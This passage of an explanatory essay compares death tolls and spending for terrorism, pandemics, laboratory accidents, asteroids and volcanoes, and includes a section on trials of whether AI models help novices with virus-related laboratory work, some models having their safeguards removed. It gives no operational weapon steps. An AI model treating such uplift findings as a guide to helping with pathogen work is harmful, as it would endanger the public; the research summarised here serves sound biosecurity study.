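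Bunn offers his inputs only as plausible guesses, and his estimate depends heavily on them. He knew of three to six attempts to get nuclear weapons or material in the previous fifteen years. If there were no others, the ten-year chance falls to between 11% and 21%. If each way of getting the material is also half as likely to succeed as he assumed, and so is building a weapon, the chance falls below 6%.

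### Mueller's much lower figure

John Mueller considers the chance that terrorists will get an atomic bomb "vanishingly small", as quoted in a Belfer Center reply to sceptics. He lists twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome. With a 50% chance of overcoming each one, its chance of overcoming them all would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, one attempt would succeed about every 1.7 million years.

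The security researcher Michael Levi did a similar calculation with assumptions much more favorable to the terrorists. If a group faces only ten obstacles and has an 80% chance of overcoming each, it succeeds about one time in ten. The two results differ by a factor of 100,000, although neither set of assumptions is obviously absurd. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the obstacles as independent. A group disciplined enough to get past the first ten is probably better than average at the next ten, so one in a million is likely too low for the most capable groups.

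Mueller's stronger evidence is about how hard the work would be to organise. Mueller and Stewart say a group would need corrupt foreign collaborators it could trust, a team of skilled scientists and technicians, a place to work, and months without anyone noticing or talking. They quote the journalist William Langewiesche, who studied the process in detail and concluded in 2007 that no group had come close to completing it. They also doubt that any government would give terrorists a weapon.

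Few terrorist groups have tried to get nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* lists al-Qaeda, groups in the North Caucasus and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the only ones known to have sought them systematically.

Allison agrees that organisation has been the terrorists' weak point. He notes that one unusually able man, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, planned September 11, and that al-Qaeda's advances in bomb-making also seem to have depended on one person. Unlike Mueller, he concludes that the danger could grow very quickly if a group found more people like them.

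### What nineteen years without an attack show

No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon anywhere. The table shows how unlikely the nineteen full years without an attack since Garwin spoke would be if each forecast were right. The last column assumes an attack would kill 200,000 people, roughly the number Garwin had in mind.

| Yearly chance | Source | Chance of no attack in 19 years | Expected deaths a year |
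|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Garwin | 1.4% | 40,000 |
| 6.9% | Allison (51% over ten years) | 26% | 14,000 |
| 3.4% | Bunn | 52% | 6,800 |
| 2% | Lewis | 68% | 4,000 |
| 1% | for comparison | 83% | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | for comparison | 99.8% | 20 |

Suppose someone in 2007 thought that the true rate was either 20% or 1% a year, and that the two were equally likely. The quiet years are 57 times as likely under the lower rate:

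0.99¹⁹ ÷ 0.8¹⁹ = 0.826 ÷ 0.0144 ≈ 57

That person should now give Garwin's figure about a 1.7% chance of being right. Their estimate for the coming year falls from 10.5%, the average of the two rates, to about 1.3%. Even someone who began 90% sure of Garwin's figure should now give it about a 14% chance.

The same record barely helps in choosing between an annual risk of 1% and one of 0.01%. Nineteen years without an attack are likely at either rate, so a person who started out thinking the two equally probable would now give 1% a probability of about 45% and 0.01% about 55%. Mueller may well be right that the risk is tiny, but the case for a figure that low has to rest on the obstacles to an attack rather than on the absence of attacks since 2007.

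Allison defended his forecast in 2018 by comparing it to a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads. One tail proves very little, and he thought only a lifetime without an attack could refute him. He then predicted, again at 51% or more, an attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024. That didn't happen either. A coin like his has a 24% chance of landing tails twice in a row, so he could still be right. But someone who in 2004 thought his figure and 1% per decade, the lowest that Bunn mentions, were equally likely to be correct should now give Allison's figure about a 20% chance. Allison concedes that he may have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

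He has a better defence, which is that governments may have changed the odds. American forces killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable material, and over 50 civilian research reactors closed or switched to a safer fuel. If the risk really was 20% a year until 2012 and 1% afterwards, the chance of nineteen quiet years would be 28%, which is not very surprising. Bunn's model also allows for large changes. Counterterrorism that removed a fifth of the capable groups and made the rest 40% less likely to succeed would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to about 15%. (Bunn gives 9.4%, but he applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk of an attack instead of the chance that an attempt succeeds.)

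Some of those changes can reverse. Allison notes that the United States and Russia stopped cooperating on nuclear security after 2014, and that the arsenals of North Korea and Pakistan are growing.

The last column of the table matters most for ranking the dangers. At Bunn's rate, nuclear attacks would slightly more than double the 2025 death toll from terrorism. At Allison's rate, they would more than triple it, but terrorism would still kill fewer people than earthquakes. Only Garwin's figure would move terrorism into third place, and the evidence of the past nineteen years weighs most heavily against that forecast.

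### Chemical and biological attacks so far

Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, and killed very few people with them.

| Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | Rajneeshee cult | 0 | 751 |
| Nerve gas in Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | 8 | hundreds |
| Nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 14 | thousands |
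| Biological releases in Japan, early 1990s | Aum Shinrikyo | 0 | none known |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | one scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | 17 |

The 27 deaths in the table are fewer than terrorists caused in an average two days of 2025.

Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything people fear a terrorist group might acquire, including thousands of members, trained scientists, its own laboratories and assets that most accounts put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leaders wanted to kill large numbers of people, and the police left them alone for years. The cult tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts harmed nobody. It then turned to chemicals, which killed 22 people in its two main attacks.

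The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an American army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone didn't prove the case. If the FBI was right, the American government had trained the man who carried out the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor in modern times, and had given him access to anthrax.

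### Why a contagious disease is different

Nerve gas and anthrax rarely spread from one person to another. As with bombs, an attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people therefore needs much more material, more accomplices or a more crowded target.

A contagious disease removes that limit. Suppose an attacker infects n people and each case leads on average to R more. If R is below one, the outbreak dies out, and

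total cases = n ÷ (1 − R)

If an attack infects 100 people and each case infects an average of 0.5 others (an R of 0.5), 200 people fall ill in total. Doubling the number of first cases doubles that total, so the number of victims depends on the attacker's effort. If R is above one, cases keep multiplying until immunity, medicine or changes in behaviour bring it below one. The number of first cases then mostly affects how soon the outbreak becomes large. The final toll depends on the disease and how people respond, and hardly at all on the attacker's budget.

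The same property makes such a weapon useless to most terrorists, because nobody can aim it and it would soon reach the attackers' own families and supporters. The astronomer Martin Rees and Steven Pinker agree in their article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) that governments and groups with specific aims will always hesitate for this reason. Rees worries instead about a lone attacker with scientific training who doesn't care who dies.

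### Wanting to attack and wanting to kill everyone

It is hard to say how many such people exist, but the number of people who commit any terrorism gives a starting point. In *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (2022), Rose Hadshar divided the yearly attacks in START's database from 2010 to 2019 by the size of various populations. The world had 1.45 attacks a year per million people, and Western countries had 0.3 per million. The highest rate she found was 57 per million, among Northern Irish nationalists.

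Even people who approve of violence rarely commit it. In the United States, there were 0.2 right-wing attacks a year for every million Republicans who told pollsters that political violence was sometimes justified. Hadshar warns against comparing the groups too closely, because she chose groups with available data and the surveys asked different questions.

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and few terrorists have goals that human extinction would serve. Hadshar therefore concludes that attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer than terrorism in general.

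Her rates can show how much the risk depends on the number of people with the necessary skill. Suppose 10,000 people could make and release a dangerous contagious disease, and they turn to terrorism at the Western rate. One of them would carry out an attack of some kind about once every 330 years. If one attacker in 1,000 wanted to kill without limit, such an attack would come about once every 330,000 years. If ten million people had the skill, it would come about once every 330 years. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but the calculation shows why cheaper and easier biology could increase the risk even if people become no more violent.

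Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, objects to base rates like these. He argues that someone who thinks the world would be better without humans has no reason to plant a bomb, since a small attack would cause suffering without achieving their aim. Such people would not appear in the record of terrorism until they had a weapon that could achieve it. That is possible, although a few groups with similar aims, including Aum, did attack with the weapons they had.

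### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as an attack, and casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker bet against him in 2017 for $400, which the winner would give to charity.

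Pinker argued, partly from base rates, that extreme events of a kind that has never happened usually continue not to happen, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still also have the knowledge and discipline to carry it out. He also thought that pessimists get credit for seeming serious whether or not they are right. Rees replied that one sudden loss can end many years of gradual progress, and that even one successful attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

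Then COVID-19 caused more than a million casualties well before the deadline. Natural pandemics didn't count, so the outcome depended on where the virus had come from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people. Pinker could have claimed the money, but both men agreed at once to wait, because they couldn't rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

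In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, checked the list shortly before the deadline and found that none had. He expected Pinker to win the bet but thought Rees would be right about the facts. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 60%.

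### COVID-19 and laboratory accidents

Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. WHO (2025) reported that its advisory group had not received much of the information needed to judge every hypothesis. In Nature's *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that they couldn't be certain. Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* that the argument intensified again in July 2026 after the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, the former head of America's infectious disease institute.

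Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, finds that the odds strongly favour an origin in research, the opposite of what most of the WHO's group concluded. He starts with odds for each hypothesis and adjusts them for each piece of evidence, such as the city of the first outbreak, the lack of a known animal host and two features of the virus's genetic sequence. Weissman calls the estimate crude. Because the method multiplies several judgements together, moderate errors in each can produce a very large error in the result.

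Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory matters for ranking dangers. If the disease killed 18 million people, that is about 320,000 a year when spread over the 56 years since 1970. Even a 10% chance of a laboratory origin would therefore add about 32,000 expected deaths a year to the record of human-caused disease, roughly the same as earthquakes. Those deaths would be attributed to careless research rather than terrorism, because the release would have been an accident. But a laboratory origin would also show that people can start a pandemic that large.

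Like COVID-19, the 1977 influenza pandemic may have started with an accident. The virus was almost identical to one from about 1950, which suggests that it had spent the years between in a freezer. Many virologists suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. The pandemic killed about 700,000 people, by a common estimate. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Even excluding COVID-19, accidents have probably killed far more people than biological terrorism has.

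### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

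The Institute then asked how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might change this estimate. The median rose to 1.5% assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected that after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The experts also thought safeguards would lower the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They expected it to fall back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

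The table multiplies these chances by three possible death tolls. The middle one is 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, implied by GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The paper estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The last toll is the Global Burden of Disease estimate for COVID-19.

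| Scenario | Yearly chance | If 100,000 die | If 1.4 million die | If 18 million die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 300 | 4,200 | 54,000 |
| AI helps half of non-experts, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 5,600 | 72,000 |
| AI helps half of non-experts, without safeguards | 1.25% | 1,250 | 17,500 | 225,000 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 21,000 | 270,000 |

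The ranking depends more on how deadly the epidemics would be than on which of these probabilities is right. Terrorism would rank below earthquakes in every row if each epidemic killed 1.4 million people, even if terrorists caused all of them. Human-caused epidemics as deadly as COVID-19 would rank above earthquakes in every row, but terrorists would be responsible for only some of those deaths because the forecasts also include accidents and releases by governments.

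### Whether AI helps people in the laboratory

The best test so far is a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) calls it the largest public trial of its kind. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their safeguards removed.

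In the trial, 5.2% of the people with AI (about four people) completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (about five). AI clearly didn't give novices the skills of virologists, but with numbers this small the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey's definition of a large outbreak also included those that cost $1 trillion, whatever the death toll. The middle half of the original estimates ranged 200-fold, from 0.005%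 to 1%, so the drop was small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

If a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the same forecasters would raise the risk to 0.7%. They predict only 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Newer evidence suggests that those predictions may be too low. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Many people had blamed the poor results on the novices' lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Bad advice is easier to fix, and the 2026 models the researchers tested gave better advice.

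AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. But the UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete one common design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

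AI safeguards depend largely on the companies that make the models. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have helped to develop weapons. Anthropic blocked them, though no law required it to (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such restrictions do little to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download and alter, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a rule to keep the most advanced models under their makers' control.

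### Skill and organisation as the remaining barrier

Sceptics think this evidence measures the wrong thing, because answering questions about viruses, or even completing a few laboratory tasks, is a small part of what an attack requires. Turner (2026) reviews the tests that AI companies and researchers use in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, and stresses that their results are far from an estimate of real-world risk. An attacker would also need money, equipment, patience and secrecy, and would have to complete many steps without a serious mistake. Pinker argues that mishaps, incompetence, betrayal and surveillance tend to ruin complicated plots.

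The record of ordinary terrorism supports him. Mueller and Stewart examined 124 plots by Islamist extremists in the United States between September 11 and the end of 2017. The authorities stopped 97 of them, and only ten killed anyone. Most of the plotters were amateurs who struggled to get even ordinary weapons. Mueller and Stewart quote the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins: "their numbers remain small, their determination limp, and their competence poor." Mueller and Stewart also found very little innovation since 2001, and most attackers still used guns, bombs and vehicles.

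This is strong evidence against a nuclear attack, which almost certainly requires a capable organisation, but weaker evidence against a biological one. A trained biologist working alone has no accomplices to betray the plan, and AI could replace some of the advice a team would provide. The typical plotter is also a poor guide to the rare exception, and with a contagious disease one exception could be enough to cause mass death. Aum's failure shows that money, laboratories and a wish to kill don't make up for a lack of skill. But if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, one skilled man killed more people with a biological weapon than the cult did.

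## What spending against each danger achieves

A danger's death toll doesn't show where the next million dollars would save the most lives. A large danger may already get all the money that people can use well, while protection against a smaller one, such as asteroid impacts, may require only better telescopes.

### Scale, neglect and tractability

The earlier formula for the deaths prevented by one more dollar, k × D ÷ s, combines a danger's scale, tractability and neglect. D is the scale, or the harm the danger does, and k is the tractability, or how much harm extra money prevents. The danger is neglected when s, the total spending against it, is low.

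Suppose a government has an extra $50 million for one of two imaginary dangers.

| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Present yearly spending | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Deaths prevented by each doubling of spending | 5,000 | 500 |
| Deaths prevented by the next $50 million | 36 | 500 |

Danger A kills 20 times as many people as danger B, but the same amount of money does about 14 times as much good against B, because it doubles B's budget and adds only 0.5% to A's.

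This advantage ends when the budget for B reaches $1 billion. At that point, an extra dollar prevents as many deaths from A as from B, and ten of every eleven further dollars should go to A. It can therefore make sense to spend the next dollar on a small danger even if most of the money should go to a larger one.

### What governments spend

The Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending*, produced by a six-member study group that included John Mueller, puts American counterterrorism spending from 2002 to 2017 at $2.8 trillion. Yearly spending, including on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, peaked at $260 billion in 2008, 16 times the 2001 level, and was still $175 billion in 2017.

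The group warns that its total could be too high or too low. Congress capped ordinary budgets in 2011 but exempted war spending, so officials labelled billions of dollars of unrelated costs as war spending. But the total leaves out classified programmes and spending by states and cities.

The table compares this with some other budgets. The figures for asteroids, volcanoes and the medical stockpile are approximate.

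| Danger | Programme | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | all US federal counterterrorism, 2002–2017 | $177 billion |
| Terrorism | US homeland security only, 2002–2017 | $61 billion |
| Pandemics and other health emergencies | US national stockpile of medical supplies, 2024 | $1 billion |
| Natural disasters | aid from all donors for prevention and preparedness, 2002–2019 | $0.9 billion |
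| Natural disasters | US federal hazard-mitigation grants, 30 years to 2021 | $0.5 billion |
| Asteroids | NASA's planetary defence programme, 2025 request | $0.3 billion |
| Volcanoes | US Geological Survey's volcano programme, 2024 | under $0.04 billion |

Wilson and Noy note that yearly aid for disaster prevention from all donors combined was slightly less than France spent on its military operation against jihadists in the Sahel. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate pandemic preparation would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, half of what the United States spent each year on homeland security alone.

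These programmes differ too much to be compared by exact ratios. The stockpile is only one part of American pandemic preparation, and the disaster grants exclude the much larger sums that owners spend on stronger buildings. Still, the differences are large enough to show that terrorism is the least neglected danger in the table.

### Whether protection explains the low toll from terrorism

Terrorists may kill few people because governments spend so much on stopping them, as Wilson and Noy concede. Former vice-president Dick Cheney said in 2009 that the security measures adopted after September 11 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. A commenter on the economics blog Econlib (2014) made a similar point about nuclear power, whose low death toll might mean either that governments can safely deregulate it or that the regulations work.

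Mueller and Stewart consider the 124 American plots from 2001 to 2017, of which the authorities stopped 97. Some of the amateurs behind these plots relied on help from FBI infiltrators, but a few might have managed an attack if left alone. Mueller and Stewart guess that if the authorities had not intervened, yearly deaths would have been 12, or perhaps 18, instead of six.

A less favourable assumption gives a figure of the same order of magnitude. The 27 plots that went ahead killed about 100 people, or 3.7 per plot. If all 124 plots had killed as many people on average, about 29 people would have died each year.

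Stopping one large plot could save more lives than stopping all the rest. In 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to blow up airliners from London to North America with liquid explosives. Prosecutors named seven flights, which could have carried about 1,500 people. Their deaths would have added more than 90 a year to the average. Mueller and Stewart reply that the police had the group under full surveillance, and that its plan was far from ready and probably had serious flaws.

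Officials often say they have stopped other plots they can't discuss. The journalist Dana Priest asked them for examples, even in general terms, and got none. Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher who had access to intelligence on plots in the United States, told Mueller he knew of no significant plot that the government had stopped and kept secret.

But even a complete list of foiled plots leaves out people who were deterred from starting one, such as someone who gave up after seeing a guarded airport. The 124 plots also took place after American forces had destroyed al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan and after it had become harder for foreign operatives to enter the United States. The estimate of 12 to 18 deaths therefore assumes that every protection except the arrests stayed in place. It also assumes that nobody new would have tried an attack once the arrests stopped.

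Mueller and Stewart doubt that security deters many attacks, because someone who can't attack an airport can find an undefended crowd. They add that many people jailed on terrorism-related charges received only short terms, and none of those released had attempted an attack by 2018. This is good evidence that the United States had few determined terrorists. But security that pushes attackers towards easier targets can save lives if those targets hold fewer people than an airliner.

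Direct evidence also shows that some protection works. After the United States began screening all airline passengers in 1973, hijackings of American planes fell from more than two dozen a year to a few. The economist William Landes estimated that screening and tougher punishment prevented 41 to 67 hijackings in four years. Many of those hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba rather than a massacre. In a 1993 study of the same period, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased.

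Palestinian attackers killed more than 400 Israelis in 2002. That year Israel moved its army back into West Bank cities, made mass arrests and began building a barrier. In 2006, attackers killed about 30. The arrests and the barrier probably explain much of the fall, and a ceasefire by several armed groups in 2005 explains part of it.

Mueller and Stewart also compare the United States with Britain, which spends about half as much on counterterrorism in proportion to its size. Each country had about six terrorism deaths a year after 2001, but Britain has only a fifth as many people, so its death rate was about five times higher. The similar death counts are therefore weak evidence for their view that the extra American spending achieved little. The difference in rates doesn't prove that the spending prevented deaths either, because the Atlantic also makes it harder for attackers to reach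 the United States.

Protection in rich countries can't explain why the worldwide toll is low. Terrorism killed 57 people in the West in 2025. If weaker protection had raised that to 5,700, the world total would have been about 11,200, still well below the yearly average for earthquakes. Most victims of terrorism live in countries with far less money for security, and some spending may have increased terrorism there. The $2.8 trillion includes spending on the war in Iraq, a country that had more than a quarter of the world's terrorist attacks in the years after September 11.

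### How many lives counterterrorism would have to save

The break-even figure of 11,797 lives a year, which Mueller and Stewart cite, comes from an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington. It values each life at $15 million, a high figure that favours counterterrorism:

lives needed = $2,831 billion ÷ $15 million = 188,740

To break even, counterterrorism spending would have had to prevent about 11,800 deaths a year for 16 years. Terrorists killed 172 people on American soil in that period, so the spending would have had to prevent 99.9% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

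This calculation counts only deaths. The test is much easier to pass using the $250 billion that Mueller and Stewart give as the full cost of September 11.

| Spending counted | Benefit counted | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| all counterterrorism | lives at $7.5 million each | 23,600 lives a year |
| all counterterrorism | lives at $15 million each | 11,800 lives a year |
| all counterterrorism | full cost of September 11 | one such attack every 17 months |
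| homeland security only | lives at $15 million each | 4,100 lives a year |
| homeland security only | full cost of September 11 | one such attack every four years |

The last row is the fairest test of domestic protection because it leaves out the wars and includes indirect harm, but it is still very hard to pass. Only the highest forecast in Clauset and Woodard's most violent scenario, with 10,000 deadly attacks a year, implies an attack as large as September 11 about every four years, and that forecast covers the whole world.

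The possibility of a nuclear attack strengthens the case for homeland security spending. If an attack would kill 200,000 people, and each life is worth $15 million, preventing it is worth $3 trillion. The homeland programmes would then pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of an attack by two percentage points. But Jeffrey Lewis estimated the entire yearly risk at 2% in 2007, so they would have to eliminate it, and most of the money goes on measures that do nothing to secure nuclear material.

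According to Just Security's *The Unknown Cost of America's Counterterrorism Efforts*, one member of the Stimson group considers terrorism a much greater threat than Mueller does but still thinks Mueller makes strong points about overspending. The break-even figures are persuasive evidence that the total budget is too high, but they don't show that every measure in it is wasteful.

### Which counterterrorism measures are good value

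In 2008 Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared two ways of preventing another September 11. They assumed that, with no new protection, such an attack would kill 3,000 people once a decade, or 300 a year on average. Stronger cockpit doors cost airlines about $40 million a year. If the doors removed a sixth of the risk, they would save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. The air marshal service, which puts armed officers on flights, cost about $900 million a year. If it removed a sixtieth of the risk, it would save five lives a year at $180 million each.

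The result depends mostly on those two fractions, which are judgements. But to match the doors, the marshals would have to be more than 200 times as effective as Stewart and Mueller assumed. So even someone who wants to spend less on counterterrorism has reason to keep the doors.

Todd Sandler, Daniel Arce and Walter Enders compared the costs and benefits of counterterrorism in 2008 for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways to spend money on global problems. They estimated that increasing defensive security worldwide by 25% would cost at least $75 billion over five years. Even if international attacks fell by a quarter, the benefits would be only about $22 billion, or 30 cents for each dollar spent.

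Closer cooperation between police forces and more work to trace terrorists' money looked like far better value. Together they would cost about $128 million a year, and the economists assumed they could prevent one attack a year that would do $1 billion of damage. That is a return of about $8 for each dollar, but it depends almost entirely on how many large attacks they stop. If they stopped one every ten years, the return would be about 80 cents for each dollar.

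American agencies have been slow to make such comparisons. Regulators who propose a new safety rule must routinely estimate its cost per life saved, as Econlib explains. Yet in 2010 a committee of the National Research Council found that none of the Department of Homeland Security's methods of risk analysis was good enough to guide its decisions. In 2017 government auditors criticised the airport security agency for not comparing the costs and effects of its measures, according to Mueller and Stewart.

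### What money achieves against natural disasters and war

The hazard-mitigation grants in the budget table pay for projects such as moving houses off flood plains and strengthening public buildings. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2017 that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saves about $6 in later losses, or about $3 for earthquake projects. These returns are ten to 20 times what Sandler and colleagues found for extra defensive security. But the averages may exaggerate what more money would achieve, because officials tend to pay for the most useful projects first.

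Strengthening an old building also costs much more than building a new one properly. In poor countries that are growing quickly, enforcing the rules for new buildings may therefore save more lives per dollar than grants to strengthen old ones. Where builders bribe inspectors, extra money for inspection could achieve very little.

Military budgets are a poor measure of spending to prevent war, because the same weapons can deter one war and make another deadlier. United Nations peacekeeping is easier to assess. Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård estimated in 2019 that the UN could have saved about 150,000 lives between 2001 and 2013 by spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, compared with having no missions. That is about $1.3 million a life. Their simulation assumes that new missions would work as well as past ones, though governments may refuse to admit peacekeepers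 to the worst wars. It also has little bearing on wars between major powers, which peacekeepers can't stop.

### What money achieves against pandemics

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of better defences against disease, such as stronger laboratories and health services. They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century would reduce the risk of human extinction from engineered diseases by one-hundredth, for example from 2% to 1.98%.

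The table applies their assumption to three estimates of the risk from engineered diseases. One column counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, and the other uses the earlier figure of 80 trillion people still to be born.

| Chance of extinction | Cost per life, people now alive | Cost per life, future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (median skilled forecaster) | $30 million | $3,100 |
| 1% (median specialist) | $300,000 | $31 |
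| 1 in 30 (Ord, including lasting collapse) | $91,000 | $9 |

The answer differs more than 300-fold between the top and bottom rows and about 10,000-fold between the columns. The 1% reduction is another guess, since nobody can measure how much a better laboratory in one country lowers the chance of extinction.

But this spending would be valuable even if pandemics posed no risk of extinction. In Madhav and colleagues' simulation, ordinary respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. If the same $250 billion prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 2.5 million lives over the century, at $100,000 each. Someone who gives no weight to future generations and thinks extinction very unlikely can still consider pandemic defences far better value than most counterterrorism.

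### What money achieves against asteroids and volcanoes

The asteroid surveys have saved nobody so far, although they cut the expected casualties from impacts by 93%, which makes asteroids look like the easiest danger to reduce. The surveys were still worth the money, because they might have found an asteroid in time to deflect it.

In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft called DART into an asteroid about 160 metres across. The impact shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. Moving a kilometre-sized asteroid would be much harder and would probably require years of warning.

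Jason Matheny (2007) calculated the value of a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids. He assumed a one in a million chance of extinction by impact this century, which the system would halve. He also assumed a population of 10 billion and a further 1.6 million years for humanity if it survived:

life-years saved = 0.5 × 0.000001 × 10 billion × 1.6 million = 8 billion

Each life-year would therefore cost $2.50. This figure depends almost entirely on the length of humanity's future. If only people alive at the time are counted, the system would save an expected 5,000 lives at $4 million each.

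NASA's new infrared telescope is cheaper, at about $1.2 billion. If its discoveries prevented half of the 180 casualties a year that Stokes and colleagues expect from undiscovered asteroids, that would be 9,000 over a century, at a cost of about $130,000 each. This is close to the estimate for pandemic defences, although pandemics kill thousands of times more people on average. But a second telescope would have far fewer dangerous asteroids left to find, while pandemic defences could use billions of dollars every year.

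Volcanoes get less money than asteroids. Yet the lowest plausible estimate of expected deaths from supereruptions, 115 a year, is similar to the remaining risk from asteroids, and the other estimates are far higher. Monitoring works well for ordinary eruptions. In 1991 American and Philippine scientists forecast the eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, and they estimate that the evacuation saved at least 5,000 lives. A similar warning before a supereruption could save people nearby, but it wouldn't stop the sulphur from reaching the stratosphere. Governments would therefore prevent more deaths from supereruptions if they spent most of the money on food.

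### How governments rank the dangers

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) assesses 95 risks. Officials choose a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, give it an impact score from one to five, and estimate its likelihood. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method and gives the results.

A pandemic gets the highest impact score, "catastrophic", and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. That is about 1–6% a year, a range that includes Madhav and colleagues' estimate of 2–3%. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) lists a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the two most severe risks in the register. UKHSA, the British health security agency, also considers respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest threat in its field.

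Terrorist attacks in public places get the second-highest impact score, "significant", and a chance above 25%. Officials judge deliberate threats over two years instead of five because they can change quickly, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those for pandemics. One of the entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks gets the highest impact score, but a chance below 0.2%.

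A terrorist attack and a pandemic score only one point apart, although COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain and the country's deadliest terrorist attack, the Lockerbie bombing, killed 270. The scores also cover effects on essential services, the economy, security and public behaviour, and each risk is scored on its most severe effects. The register is meant to guide emergency planners on what to prepare for, not to divide a budget.

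The US Congress asked for an assessment of threats to civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, climate change and artificial intelligence. Terrorism is not one of the six, although the section on pandemics includes deliberate releases of pathogens.

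RAND's team compared how widely each danger could do harm and how good the evidence about it is, but didn't rank the dangers in a single order. They expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and the risk from pandemics and nuclear war to rise. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about the chance of a laboratory accident or an engineered disease.

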